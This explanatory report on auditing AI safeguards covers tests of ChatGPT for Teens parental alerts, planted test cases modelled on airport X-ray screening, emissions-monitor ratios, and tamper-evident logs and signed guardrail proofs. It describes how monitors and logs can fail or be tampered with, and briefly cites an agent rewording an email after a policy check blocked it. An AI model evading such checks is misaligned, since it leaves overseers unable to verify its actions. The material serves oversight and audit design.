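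Testers could also easily leave Study mode during hours a parent had set for it. *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026) reports that the institute treated this as a failure, but OpenAI told Axios it was intentional. If so, leaving Study mode is a permitted override. The test shows that students can do it, but whether that counts as a failure depends on what the company promised parents.

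### Alerts that did not arrive

To find out what triggers a parental alert, the institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent's account before starting a conversation. The testers played four teenagers: one considering suicide, one harming herself and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them included explicit disclosures, but none produced an alert.

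Press reports of this result differ. The Los Angeles Times wrote that a handful of alerts followed the conversations on the new accounts. According to the assessment, all four alerts came from two other accounts that the institute was using for its longer mental-health tests.

One of those accounts received 990 prompts before the launch, 541 of which the psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource. It produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. The other received 450 prompts after the launch, 251 of which needed a crisis resource, and produced two alerts, each within an hour of the testing on that topic. These alerts came much faster than in 2025, but two are too few to establish a typical delay.

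Both of the long-running accounts produced alerts, and none of the new ones did. This comparison is more informative than the rate per prompt, which was 0.5% (four alerts for the 792 prompts that needed a crisis resource). The rate per prompt is misleading because a parent doesn't need a separate alert for every message, and OpenAI may intend to send one for a whole episode.

The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how severe a disclosure is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework might not trigger an alert the first time they mention suicide. The results fit this explanation, but the long-running accounts also differed from the new ones because they were paid and gave the system many more chances to detect something.

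Suppose each crisis message has a 1% chance of triggering an alert, regardless of what came before. An account that sends 20 such messages then has an 18% chance of producing at least one alert, and one that sends 250 has a 92% chance. The long-running accounts would produce most of the alerts even though the system did not use their history.

The dates also make the history explanation less certain. One of the post-launch alerts is dated 28 August, only three days after that round of testing began, so unless the testers had already been using the account, it had days rather than weeks of sensitive history. The other is dated 11 September, the day after OpenAI switched on alerts for eating disorders. New accounts that discussed only eating disorders before 10 September probably could not have triggered an alert.

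### What zero alerts can prove

Suppose there were exactly 12 new accounts. If each had the same chance p of producing an alert, and the accounts were independent, the chance of seeing no alerts would be

(1 − p)¹²

If p were 50%, the chance of no alerts would be about 1 in 4,100, so the result is strong evidence that the system does not usually work. If p were 22%, the chance would be about 5%, the usual cut-off for 95% confidence, so the test is compatible with any alert rate from zero up to about 22%. In general, the upper limit after n independent tests with no alerts is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

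Twelve accounts can support the claim that alerts are unreliable, but not the claim that they never work on new accounts. A system that alerts parents to one explicit disclosure in five would still disappoint most parents.

However, the accounts may not have been independent. They shared four personas, a testing team and a region (the San Francisco Bay Area), and the testers linked all of them shortly before use. If three accounts with the same persona send nearly the same messages, a classifier is likely to classify them the same way, so the second and third add little information. The upper limit therefore depends on how many independent results the 12 accounts effectively provide.

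| How the 12 accounts are related | Independent results | Highest alert rate compatible with no alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 12 | 22% |
| Accounts with the same persona are partly alike | about 6 | 39% |
| Accounts with the same persona always give the same result | 4 | 53% |
| One shared cause stopped every alert | 1 | 95% |

In the last row, adding accounts doesn't help. If something about the set-up prevented all alerts, 100 accounts with the same set-up would also have produced none, even though the alerts might work for nearly everyone else.

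### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI argues there was such a shared cause. It told the institute that a parent's and a teenager's accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. In a statement published in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), the company said most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the controls were fully active. If so, it said, the tests would not establish whether the alerts work as designed.

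The institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, said several had passed the activation period and still produced no alerts, according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that the institute confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the teen features were fully launched, but a launched feature can still be inactive on a newly linked account.

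The strength of the result depends on how many accounts "several" refers to. If five independent accounts had passed the activation period, the highest alert rate compatible with the result is 45%. If only three had, it is 63%. OpenAI's objection therefore weakens the result considerably but does not invalidate it.

The testers had little chance of knowing about the delay, because an earlier version of OpenAI's help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, did not mention it. The newer version, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, says it may take "up to a few hours" before alerts can be sent. Parents could not have known either. Some of them probably link accounts because they have just noticed something worrying, and the first few hours may matter most for those families. But the delay doesn't affect a teenager who linked an account months ago, so a test run entirely within those hours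 would not show how well that teenager's alerts work.

Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that OpenAI also says a technical issue may have delayed messages. This would help explain the result, but it is a weak defence of the safeguard unless the issue affected only the testers. If it also delayed alerts to real families, the test found a real failure.

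OpenAI says its own larger-scale data show an increase in crisis hotline resources displayed to under-18 users over the same period. Fried doesn't say whether this is a count or a share of conversations. If it is a count, OpenAI and the institute could both be right. Suppose ChatGPT showed a hotline in 1,000 of 3,000 crisis conversations before the launch and in 1,150 of 5,000 afterwards. The number of displays would have risen by 15%, while the share would have fallen from 33% to 23%, as it did in the institute's test.

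Both sides have interests in the outcome. OpenAI is defending a product, and the Youth AI Safety Institute receives money from industry, including the OpenAI Foundation. The institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* states that the institute keeps complete editorial independence. The institute lets companies comment on factual matters before publication, and OpenAI reviewed a draft of this assessment. The funding would be more worrying if the institute had praised the product. But Common Sense Media campaigns on this issue and sponsored Adam's Law, a new California statute that covers parental alerts, so it has some interest in finding that existing alerts fail.

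### Records that would settle the dispute

OpenAI could resolve most of the disagreement by releasing its records for the test accounts. An alert can fail at several stages, and the testers could see only whether one arrived.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| When the testers linked each pair of accounts, and when alerts became active | Which conversations were fair tests of the alerts |
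| The classifier's score and decision for each message | Whether the system detected the disclosures |
| When reviewers read each flag, and what they decided | Whether flags waited too long or staff dismissed them |
| When OpenAI sent each alert, with confirmation of delivery | Whether alerts went missing on the way to the parent |
| When the technical issue began and ended, and how many accounts it affected | Whether real families also missed alerts |

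The privacy concerns that usually justify a company's withholding conversations about suicide hardly apply here, because the teenagers are fictional and the testers could consent to the release. The institute could also publish the date, persona, length and linking time of every conversation, which would show how many accounts had passed the three hours. OpenAI says most of the testing "may have" ended too early, but its records should show whether it did.

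These records would explain what happened to a dozen or so accounts, but not establish how well alerts work for teenagers in general. In August, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took and how often the system failed to send one. OpenAI can answer the first two questions from its logs, but not the third.

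### Teenagers with adult accounts

The institute also tested whether the teen protections reach teenagers who register as adults. These users get the protections only if OpenAI's age-prediction system identifies them as minors. Testers opened several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and used them as young adolescents would, sending about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days. They discussed middle-school homework, summer camps and needing a parent's permission, and some said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to teen mode.

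OpenAI replied that its system deliberately relies on several signals besides stated age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. Users get some added protection in the meantime, though less than in teen mode. The institute's seven-day test therefore shows that teen mode doesn't start quickly, but can't rule out that it starts later. Running the same accounts for three weeks would have shown whether it does.

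OpenAI's system uses signals about when and how people use an account, as well as what they discuss. An adult who sends hundreds of test prompts in a week may behave very differently from a 13-year-old, even if the messages are convincing. If the system left that account in adult mode, it would have correctly classified the tester as an adult.

### Fictional weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have used planted test cases for many years. Security screeners look at thousands of X-ray images of bags and almost never see a bomb, so a log of the weapons they find can't show how many they miss. A system called threat image projection adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. The screeners don't know which images have been altered.

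*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, by Hofer and Schwaninger, describes the feedback screeners receive. If a screener doesn't respond to a planted image within a set time, a message tells them they missed it. Another message confirms a correct detection. If the screener reports a threat when the software has planted nothing, the machine displays a message saying so, because the object may be real or the screener may be mistaken.

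A screener's hit rate is the share of planted images they detect. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport, and earlier studies reported about 80% to 90%. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

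Covert tests, in which people try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint, have produced much worse results. Wired's *Airport Passenger Screening* (2006) reports that American screeners missed 70% of knives, 60% of fake bombs and 30% of guns in tests between November 2001 and February 2002. In a later series, testers got bomb-making parts through in all 21 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the detection rate for such parts was at most about 13%. The German police also run unannounced tests, and *Humans Are Still the Critical Factor in Aviation Security* (Krüger and Suchan, 2015) calls the recent results alarming.

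These figures come from different countries and periods, so they can't show how much a hit rate overstates real detection. A fair comparison would require testing the same screeners with both planted images and covert tests in the same months. Still, there are good reasons to expect planted images to be easier to detect.

One problem with planted test images is that some look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 planted images from their airport, and 34% showed either a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These faults were much more common when the software added the weapon to loose items in a tray (65%) than to a bag (8%). Screeners who recognise a planted image may get credit for spotting the software's mistake rather than the weapon.

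This probably can't explain most of the gap. Even if the screeners detected every unrealistic image, they would still have had to detect about 82% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall, far above the 40% detection rate for fake bombs in the American tests.

The choice of items and the scope of the test may matter more. The software draws on a fixed library of images, while a covert tester can take a device apart or hide it in an unusual place. Covert testers can also attach objects to their bodies, which a baggage X-ray doesn't scan. Covert tests therefore measure detection across the whole checkpoint, including ways around the X-ray, rather than only at the X-ray itself, as planted images do.

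Planting images also improves the screening. People are worse at finding things that almost never appear, so frequent fictional weapons help screeners stay alert for real ones. The messages also give screeners feedback they would otherwise lack. Because the planted images appear during normal shifts, the hit rate reflects how screeners perform in ordinary work, which a separate exam would not.

### Planting cases in an AI system

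An AI company could test its classifiers and reviewers in much the same way. Inserting mock-harmful conversations before the classifier would test both the classifier and the people who read its flags, while inserting them directly into the reviewers' queue would test only the reviewers. The practice might make human reviewers more alert, as it does screeners, but it would not improve a fixed classifier.

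The log has to mark planted cases in a field that reviewers can't see. Harmful conversations are so rare that planted cases can outnumber them even in a small test. In the earlier example, the classifier raised 5,000 flags from a million conversations. If the company planted 10,000 test cases, a rate of 1%, and the classifier detected 60% of them, it would raise another 6,000 flags. The company's published total would more than double unless it excluded the test flags. The company would need far fewer than 10,000 cases, since 200 are enough for a useful estimate.

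Test cases similar to the examples the company used to train the classifier would probably be too easy. Outside experts could instead write cases in different styles and languages, and add new ones whenever a court case or incident report reveals something the safeguard missed.

Even realistic planted cases can't measure coverage, just as the X-ray hit rate doesn't count weapons that never go through the machine. These tests also have to stop before the response reaches the public, because a company can't tell a real parent that their child may be suicidal just to check that the message arrives. Testing delivery requires consenting adults with test accounts.

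### Making test accounts behave like real ones

Reviewers may suspect that an account is a test. OpenAI's reviewers might see an account opened that afternoon, linked to a parent at once and used only to discuss a crisis. They could reasonably decide that it was a test and send no alert, which would make the safeguard look worse than it is. If a company took extra care with accounts it recognised as tests, the safeguard would look better than it is.

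The testers' behaviour can also be unrealistic. Adults who play teenagers in crisis tend to be explicit, because a vague message would make a missed alert hard to interpret. Real teenagers may joke, hint or change the subject. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Engadget that American teenagers talk about distress differently from those in the Netherlands or Singapore. The institute ran all of its tests from the San Francisco Bay Area. A safeguard that misses explicit disclosures will probably miss subtle ones too, but catching explicit disclosures is much weaker evidence that it would catch subtle ones.

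Safeguards that respond to accumulated behaviour are especially hard to test. Across nearly 2,000 prompts in teen mode, the institute's testers saw only two reminders to take a break, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts spread across separate chats. A tester could therefore have concluded that the reminders didn't exist or that they worked, depending on the length of the chats they used.

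A better test of parental alerts would start weeks before the first crisis message. Testers could open 60 accounts, link them to parents at least a week in advance and use them for homework and ordinary conversation. Different people would write the messages for each account, and the crises would happen on different days. A random half of the accounts would also have earlier conversations about self-harm. If none of the 60 produced an alert, the highest alert rate compatible with that result would be about 5%. If the accounts with earlier self-harm conversations produced many more alerts than the others, that would be good evidence for the institute's explanation.

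This would cost more and raise some ethical problems. Reviewers who read a fictional crisis have less time for real ones, so testers should use no more accounts than they need. OpenAI could call the police about a persona who threatens other people, so testers should avoid such personas unless they have arranged it with the company. A service's terms may also forbid registering with a false age, in which case the company could close the accounts.

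Asking for permission solves the legal problem but may show the company which accounts to watch. To avoid this, the testers could agree with the company on the dates and general methods, and give the list of accounts to a third party, who would release it after the test. The company could then match the accounts to its records, and neither side could change the list once it knew the results.

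## Log designs that reveal their own gaps

Test accounts and outside records can expose gaps in a log, but they take time and cover only a sample. Engineers can also design the log so that missing entries are visible. The first step is to record every time the safeguard should have run, whether or not it did.

### How often a car's emissions monitors run

Cars sold in California have software that tests the parts that keep the exhaust clean, such as the catalytic converter. Each test is called a *monitor*. If a monitor finds the same fault on two trips, the car usually turns on the "check engine" light. If the light is off, either the parts are working or the monitor hasn't run.

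The state's Air Resources Board, CARB, had found cars whose monitors did not run as often as required, and it could not easily judge this from the material that manufacturers submitted. It therefore made the cars keep count. Under the CARB rule, manufacturers must design each monitor to reach a minimum ratio:

ratio = trips on which the monitor could have detected a fault ÷ trips that were long enough to count

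A trip normally counts in the denominator if the engine has run for at least ten minutes, including at least five minutes at 25 miles per hour or more and 30 seconds of continuous idling. Driving in very cold weather or at high altitude doesn't count. The minimum ratio is 0.336 for the catalyst monitor and many others, 0.260 for some monitors that depend on a cold start, and 0.520 for those that detect larger fuel-vapour leaks.

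Suppose a driver starts a car 400 times in a year. 250 of the trips are long enough to count, and the catalyst monitor could have detected a fault on 90 trips. The ratio is 90 ÷ 250 = 0.36, which is above the minimum. With 80 trips instead of 90, it would be 0.32, which is too low.

Counting the 250 trips lets an auditor see how much driving went unchecked. They are not opportunities in the sense used so far, since the car probably had nothing wrong with it on most of them.

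Several details of the rule make the ratio harder to manipulate. A monitor gets no credit for a run in which it could only have returned a pass, and generally none for an inconclusive result. If several monitors test the same part, the car reports the one with the lowest ratio. The car counts engine starts separately, so an auditor would see that 150 of the 400 trips did not qualify and could ask why. Manufacturers can't use the ratio to control the monitor, for example by running it less often once the ratio is safely above the minimum.

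However, when a fault disables a monitor, the car stops adding to both counts, so the ratio stays the same no matter how long the monitor is disabled. An inspector has to find the problem from the stored fault code instead.

A high ratio also doesn't mean that the monitor detects small faults. For diesel passenger cars of model years 2026 to 2028, CARB's *Final Regulation Order* in effect lets manufacturers trade coverage for sensitivity. The monitor for the particle filter can have a ratio of 0.336 and detect a failure before emissions exceed 17.5 milligrams of soot per mile, or have a ratio of only 0.150 and detect one before they exceed 10 milligrams. An AI company makes a similar choice if it runs a slow, accurate classifier on some conversations instead of a fast, crude one on all of them.

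Some drivers also erased the record by disconnecting the battery before an inspection, which cleared the fault codes and turned off the light. In a 2002 staff report, CARB explained that "readiness flags" were developed to prevent this. The flags show which monitors have run since the memory was last cleared, so a recently cleared memory looks incomplete instead of healthy. But inspectors could also turn away an honest driver whose mechanic had just cleared the codes after a repair. CARB proposed that cars also record the distance driven since the last clearing, which would help inspectors distinguish these drivers from those trying to cheat. Since 1 October 2025, a car has needed all its readiness monitors set to pass California's inspection, according to *BAR's 2026 OBD readiness monitor regulations explained*.

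Under the state's enforcement rules, reproduced on the legal website Justia, CARB can test the ratio itself rather than rely on the manufacturers' figures, and can order recalls over problems with the diagnostic system.

An AI company could publish the same kind of ratio for a classifier by dividing the number of messages the classifier checked by the number the service answered. Here is an example with invented numbers for one day of a chatbot's use.

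| Where users wrote | Messages answered | Messages checked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 6,000,000 | 5,940,000 | 0.99 |
| Phone app | 3,400,000 | 3,298,000 | 0.97 |
| Voice mode | 600,000 | 162,000 | 0.27 |
| **All** | **10,000,000** | **9,400,000** | **0.94** |

The classifier checks only about a quarter of what people say in voice mode, even though the overall ratio is 0.94. If the company had to report its lowest ratio, as carmakers do, it would publish 0.27. The count of answered messages should come from a different system than the classifier, such as the servers that send the replies. Otherwise, a message that never reached the classifier could be missing from both counts.

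### Signals, sequence numbers and settings

An hour without activations can mean that nothing happened or that the safeguard stopped working. A classifier that flags 5,000 conversations a month averages about seven an hour. If the flags are independent and evenly spread, the chance of an hour with none is about 1 in 1,000, so such an hour is a warning that the classifier may have failed. Failures are harder to notice when alarms are rare. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents raised no alerts of the highest severity in five months, and that part of the log would have looked the same if the monitor had lost the ability to raise them.

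A regular signal that the safeguard is still running, called a *heartbeat*, helps to tell these cases apart. If the classifier writes an entry every minute and the entries stop at 2.14 p.m., an auditor knows when the gap began. But a program can keep sending heartbeats after it has stopped receiving messages. Sending a known harmful test message through the classifier every few minutes and logging the result is better, because it also tests whether the classifier still receives and flags messages.

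Sequence numbers show how many entries are missing. If a log goes from request 4,017 to request 4,019, the entry for 4,018 is missing. The service has to assign the number when the request arrives, before any safeguard handles it. If the logging software assigns numbers only when it writes entries, an event it fails to write gets no number and leaves no gap. A large service also needs a list of its servers, because each one may keep its own series, and a whole series could be missing without leaving a gap in the others.

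An auditor who knows how many entries are missing can calculate the worst-case bounds described earlier. But sequence numbers would not have exposed the Copilot fault, because Copilot wrote an entry but left out the file's name. To catch that, someone has to check that every entry contains the required fields.

The log should also record every change to a safeguard's settings, including the old and new values, the time and the person responsible. But this record can have gaps too, as Datadog's researchers found in Copilot Studio. Cars offer a partial solution. According to CARB, they report the version number of their emissions software and a second number, calculated from the software, that helps inspectors detect tampering. An AI company could include a similar number, calculated from the classifier and its settings, in every heartbeat. If the number changed and the log showed no corresponding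 change, an auditor would know that an entry was missing.

### One outcome for every request

A company can also record exactly one outcome for every request, so the outcomes must add up to the number of requests received. If a chatbot's servers receive 1,000,000 requests in a day, the log must contain 1,000,000 outcomes.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Answered | 969,000 |
| Refused | 21,000 |
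| Blocked | 5,000 |
| Error | 3,000 |
| **Total with an outcome** | **998,000** |
| **Received** | **1,000,000** |

The log has no outcome for 2,000 requests, a gap the company would not see if it logged only the 5,000 blocks. These requests might be harmless, such as those from users who closed the page, but the company now knows it has to explain them.

Totals can match by accident. If the software logs 500 requests twice and loses another 500, the total is still correct. Matching the entries by request number would reveal both the duplicates and the losses. Florida's interlock vendors made similar errors, paying twice for some installations and not at all for others.

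Balanced totals also don't show whether each outcome is right. The total stays the same if the model that labels refusals counts 4,000 of them as answers. And if the classifier times out and the service replies anyway, the request is correctly logged as "answered" even though nothing checked it. The log therefore needs a second field for the check, with values such as "passed", "flagged" and "did not run".

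Logs of AI agents need a longer list of outcomes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes six actions besides allowing or denying a step, including pausing it, changing it, passing it to a person and undoing it afterwards. A step waiting for a person's approval has no final outcome yet, so the log has to count it as pending for the totals to balance.

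### Hash chains

Sequence numbers and balanced totals don't help if someone can edit the log and make everything consistent again. A *hash chain* makes such edits easier to detect. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. Changing one letter gives a completely different fingerprint, and finding a second text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

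In a hash chain, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. The fingerprints in this example have three characters, while real ones often have 64.

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request 101 answered | none | 7c1 |
| 2 | Request 102 blocked | 7c1 | e40 |
| 3 | Request 103 answered | e40 | 2b9 |

Each entry's fingerprint is calculated from its text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes entry 2 from "blocked" to "answered", its fingerprint changes from e40 to, say, 5d8, which no longer matches the e40 recorded in entry 3. The person could replace e40 with 5d8 in entry 3, but that would change entry 3's own fingerprint from 2b9.

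A company that controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint after the change. The new chain will be consistent, so nobody could detect the edit from the log alone. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain.

Someone outside the company can detect both kinds of tampering if they hold the latest fingerprint. If an auditor received 2b9 at 9.05, a chain that now ends in e40 or anything else cannot be the one that existed then. The company can still rewrite whatever it has logged since it last handed over a fingerprint, which with hourly deliveries is up to an hour of entries.

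Even an outside copy won't expose an event that the software never logged. If the software had skipped request 102 and logged 103 right after 101, the chain would have been valid from the start, and the auditor's copy would match it. Only the missing number would reveal the gap. A hash chain also protects false entries just as it protects true ones. If Ben's interlock had used one, the false pass that his sober friend blew for him would now be very hard to alter.

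*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks logs by how well they resist tampering. From weakest to strongest, they are logs that anyone with access can edit unnoticed, logs that only allow additions, hash chains, and digitally signed records. A signature lets outsiders check who vouched for a record. But if the company holds the signing key, it can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original, so signatures don't replace the outside copy. Only two of the approaches to auditing and controlling AI agents surveyed in the paper had any protection of this kind.

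### Signed evidence that a safeguard ran

A company could keep a perfect log of a safeguard that it had quietly weakened or switched off. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets users check whether this has happened. The system uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that can issue signed statements about the program running inside it.

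The developer puts a publicly available safeguard into the sealed area, together with a small program that passes everything the AI agent receives and writes through the safeguard. The hardware fingerprints this software. The developer then loads the agent, which can stay secret. For each reply, the hardware signs a statement containing the software's fingerprint and a fingerprint of the user's message and the reply. The user checks the signature and confirms that the software's fingerprint in the statement matches one calculated from the published code.

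The researchers tested the system by changing a line of the safeguard's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed statement in 100, and the reply in another 100. The check detected the tampering every time.

A valid statement proves that the published software handled that message and produced that reply, but not that the safeguard judged the message correctly. The content filter in the experiment, Llama Guard 3, detected only 54% of unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. At that detection rate, the statements for 100 unsafe messages could all be valid even though the filter missed about 46 of them. Because the safeguard's code is public, a dishonest developer can also practise getting harmful replies past it. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the statements as proof of safety.

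The user still has to trust some outsiders. In the experiment, Amazon ran the sealed hardware, and the filter ran on an outside service that the sealed program contacted over the internet. The statement could therefore show that the program called that service, but the user had to trust that the service used the right filter.

Each signed statement also covers only one reply, so an auditor would have to compare the number of statements with the number of replies to learn how many replies went out without one. The method could produce signed records of refusals too, since a refusal is a reply, but a count of them would have the same limits as any other count of activations.

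This work is at an early stage. Jin and colleagues presented their work at a workshop, and several of them work for Sahara AI, the company that released the code. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, includes auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. It is a research agenda, not a technical standard, and it cautions that practice and evidence are much more mature for some principles than for others.

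### Debugging logs and audit evidence

Engineers keep debugging logs to find out why software failed. They can leave out routine events or change the format whenever they like, because they mostly write the logs for themselves. An auditor needs records that people other than those engineers can use to answer their own questions months later. Tallam writes that audit "is not logging tagged for compliance" and should produce evidence for auditors, regulators and incident investigators.

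Nian and colleagues give the example of a company's AI agent that reads customer records and then emails someone information it shouldn't have disclosed. A log might record both actions but omit that a policy check blocked the first version of the email, that the agent reworded it, and that a person approved the second version. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules or evaded them.

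Sometimes a log lacks the information needed to decide whether anyone broke a rule. If a company requires human approval for every outgoing email but its log has no field for approvals, even a million entries won't show whether it complied. Nian and colleagues therefore add "undecidable" to the usual verdicts of compliance and violation. Suppose an auditor examines 10,000 emails and finds that 9,000 complied, 50 broke the rule and 950 are undecidable. The compliance rate is between 90% and 99.5%. Leaving out the undecidable cases would give 99.4%, near the top of that range.

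Nian and colleagues mostly argue for better records, but they also report measurements from related projects. One of these, Aegis, checks each action an agent proposes before it happens and writes a signed, hash-chained record. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. Even if real attackers use similar methods, a perfect result on 48 attacks is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 94%. Aegis typically added 8.3 milliseconds to an action, which is very little compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model takes to respond.

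A second project hid a statistical signal in each agent's writing to try to identify which agent had written each part of a text when the usual logs were missing. The method correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the text in the main tests, but only 22% to 24% in a harder test that removed all the agents' identifiers. Other methods attributed at most 4% correctly in that test. Events can therefore be partly reconstructed afterwards, but this is a poor substitute for recording them.

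The third measurement is a scan of six open-source agent projects, which found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that counting these code flaws doesn't directly measure how well anyone could audit the projects.

Tallam has tested only the decision-making part of his system, not yet the full system with a live agent. Each decision took a few millionths of a second, and the records exposed tampering as intended. Neither paper shows that auditors of a deployed product reach better conclusions with these records than with ordinary logs.

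### Privacy

Recording every request, including harmless ones, could expose far more people than a log of activations does. A leak, a subpoena or a curious employee could reveal what millions of people asked a chatbot about their health, marriages or politics. Some people might also stop asking for help if they knew the company kept every request.

Much of what an auditor needs, including the ratio, the heartbeats and the balanced totals, doesn't have to include any content. But if a ten-person office has one self-harm flag in a month, colleagues may guess whose it was, so the company should combine small groups before publishing.

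But counts can't show whether the safeguard classified conversations correctly. Someone has to read conversations to check that, so a company could keep a random sample and delete the rest after a short period. In the earlier example, about 5,000 of 1,000,000 conversations were dangerous. If the company kept 1 in 100, the sample would contain about 50 of them, enough to estimate the classifier's detection rate to within about 14 percentage points. Keeping 1 in 10 would narrow that to about 4 points, but the company would have to store 100,000 conversations, and reading them all would take one person about four years. The smaller sample is probably a reasonable compromise for common harms, but planted test cases are more practical for very rare ones.

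An outside custodian can hold fingerprints of messages instead of the conversations themselves. If each link in the chain is built from these fingerprints, the company can delete a message on schedule without breaking the chain. An auditor could still confirm that the entry existed and where it came in the order, but not what the user wrote. Anyone with the fingerprints could try to identify a short message by calculating the fingerprints of likely sentences and looking for a match. Adding a long random string to each message before calculating its fingerprint prevents this, as long as the company keeps the string secret and deletes it with the message.

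The custodian can also choose which entries to check. Before the company deletes a day's conversations, the custodian draws 300 request numbers at random, and the company has to produce the matching entries. If 1% of the entries are missing or altered, the custodian has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Because the company doesn't know the numbers in advance, it can't prepare only the entries that will be checked.

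### Cost

Most of these records need little storage. An entry with a request number, time, outcome, software version and fingerprint might take 200 bytes, so a billion requests would need about 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Signed evidence of execution is slower and more expensive to produce. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, generating replies and running the safeguard took 25% to 38% longer inside the sealed area, and signing each statement added about a tenth of a second. Renting the computer cost about $138 a month instead of $7.50, or 18.5 times as much. The total cost of running the agent would rise by a smaller factor, because it also includes what the developer pays for the AI model. A small developer whom nobody has reason to trust might find this worthwhile. A large company could start with the services where a disabled safeguard would do the most harm.

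The larger expense is probably changing existing systems and investigating the gaps that the new records reveal. California gave carmakers time for this. CARB applied the ratio to 30% of 2005 models, 60% of 2006 models and all models from 2007. Early on, it also generally accepted a ratio of 0.100 for a vehicle's first three years under the rule. A regulator of AI companies could similarly start by requiring them to publish the share of messages their safeguards check, then set a minimum share once it knew what they could achieve.

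## What an audit of AI safeguards can conclude

Better logs would give auditors of AI safeguards more evidence, but auditors would still have to decide how much they can conclude from it. Many methods for checking logs come from alcohol interlocks, and some apply to AI better than others.

### How far the interlock comparison holds

Interlocks and AI safeguards both have some users who want to defeat them, and both are supplied by companies that also hold the data and can benefit from the numbers they report.

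An interlock log does not record trips in other cars, just as a chatbot log does not record conversations with other chatbots. Switching chatbots is easier because it takes seconds and the user doesn't have to borrow anything. Washington's auditors could measure how many drivers had not installed an interlock because the state had a list of 65,782 people who were supposed to install one. Nobody has a list of the chatbot users who will ask for help with a weapon or become suicidal. Interlock users are also mostly convicted offenders who did not choose the device, while most chatbot users probably never ask for anything a safeguard should block. The share of drivers who bypass an interlock is therefore a poor estimate of the share of chatbot users who bypass a filter.

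The comparison is weakest for detection, because an interlock measures breath alcohol while a classifier has to determine whether a conversation is dangerous. Vadlamani and colleagues contrast this with fairness audits, where American regulators have a "four-fifths rule": a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. An auditor can check that by dividing two numbers. They write that much work on AI safety instead assumes that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it".

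An auditor who publishes a detection rate also has to publish the definition of "dangerous" used to calculate it. Suppose two experts read the same 1,000 conversations. One marks 60 as dangerous, and the classifier flagged 30 of those, a detection rate of 50%. The other counts only explicit statements and marks 40, of which the classifier flagged 28, or 70%. Neither expert has made a mistake, but their definitions differ. Vadlamani and colleagues add that large audits need automatic filters to select the relevant data, and that these filters can introduce errors. If a filter drops vaguely worded messages, results on the remaining messages will make the classifier look better than it is.

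Auditors of AI safeguards have a clear advantage over auditors of ignition interlocks because they can recheck real past uses for missed cases. An expert can read a stored conversation months later, or an auditor can run a newer classifier on it. If an interlock's sensor read 0.01 when the driver's true level was 0.05, nobody can test that breath again. Rechecking works only if the company has kept the conversation, and the text still doesn't show who was typing or whether they meant what they wrote.

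The conflict of interest is at least as serious for AI. A state can require interlock vendors to hand over every reading, but an AI company usually chooses what to publish. The company may not always want to report a high count of flags, though. In the Raine case, the family used OpenAI's flags as evidence against it, so a developer that expects lawsuits could have a reason to flag less.

Evidence about how people respond also matters more for AI safeguards, because many of them only flag a conversation and, unlike a lockout, depend on someone acting on the flag.

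Auditors of AI safeguards can therefore ask the same questions as auditors of interlocks, but they need separate evidence to answer them. Reoffending was about 64% lower while drivers had an interlock, which is good evidence that interlocks work but isn't evidence that a chatbot's self-harm classifier does.

### An audit that declined to conclude

Minnesota's legislature required an audit of how the state's interlock programme affects reoffending and public safety. *Ignition Interlock Device Program* (Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor, 2025) contains a good deal of data on both, but its summary states that the auditors "did not conclude on whether the Ignition Interlock Device Program is effective".

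The main figures, mostly for 2019 to 2023, show why someone might have been tempted to.

| Group | People | Had a later impaired-driving offence | Had an alcohol-related crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before enrolling | 34,674 | not applicable | 14.8% |
| While enrolled | 42,930 | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| After completing the programme | 24,354 | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Never enrolled | 81,773 | 10.9% | not given |

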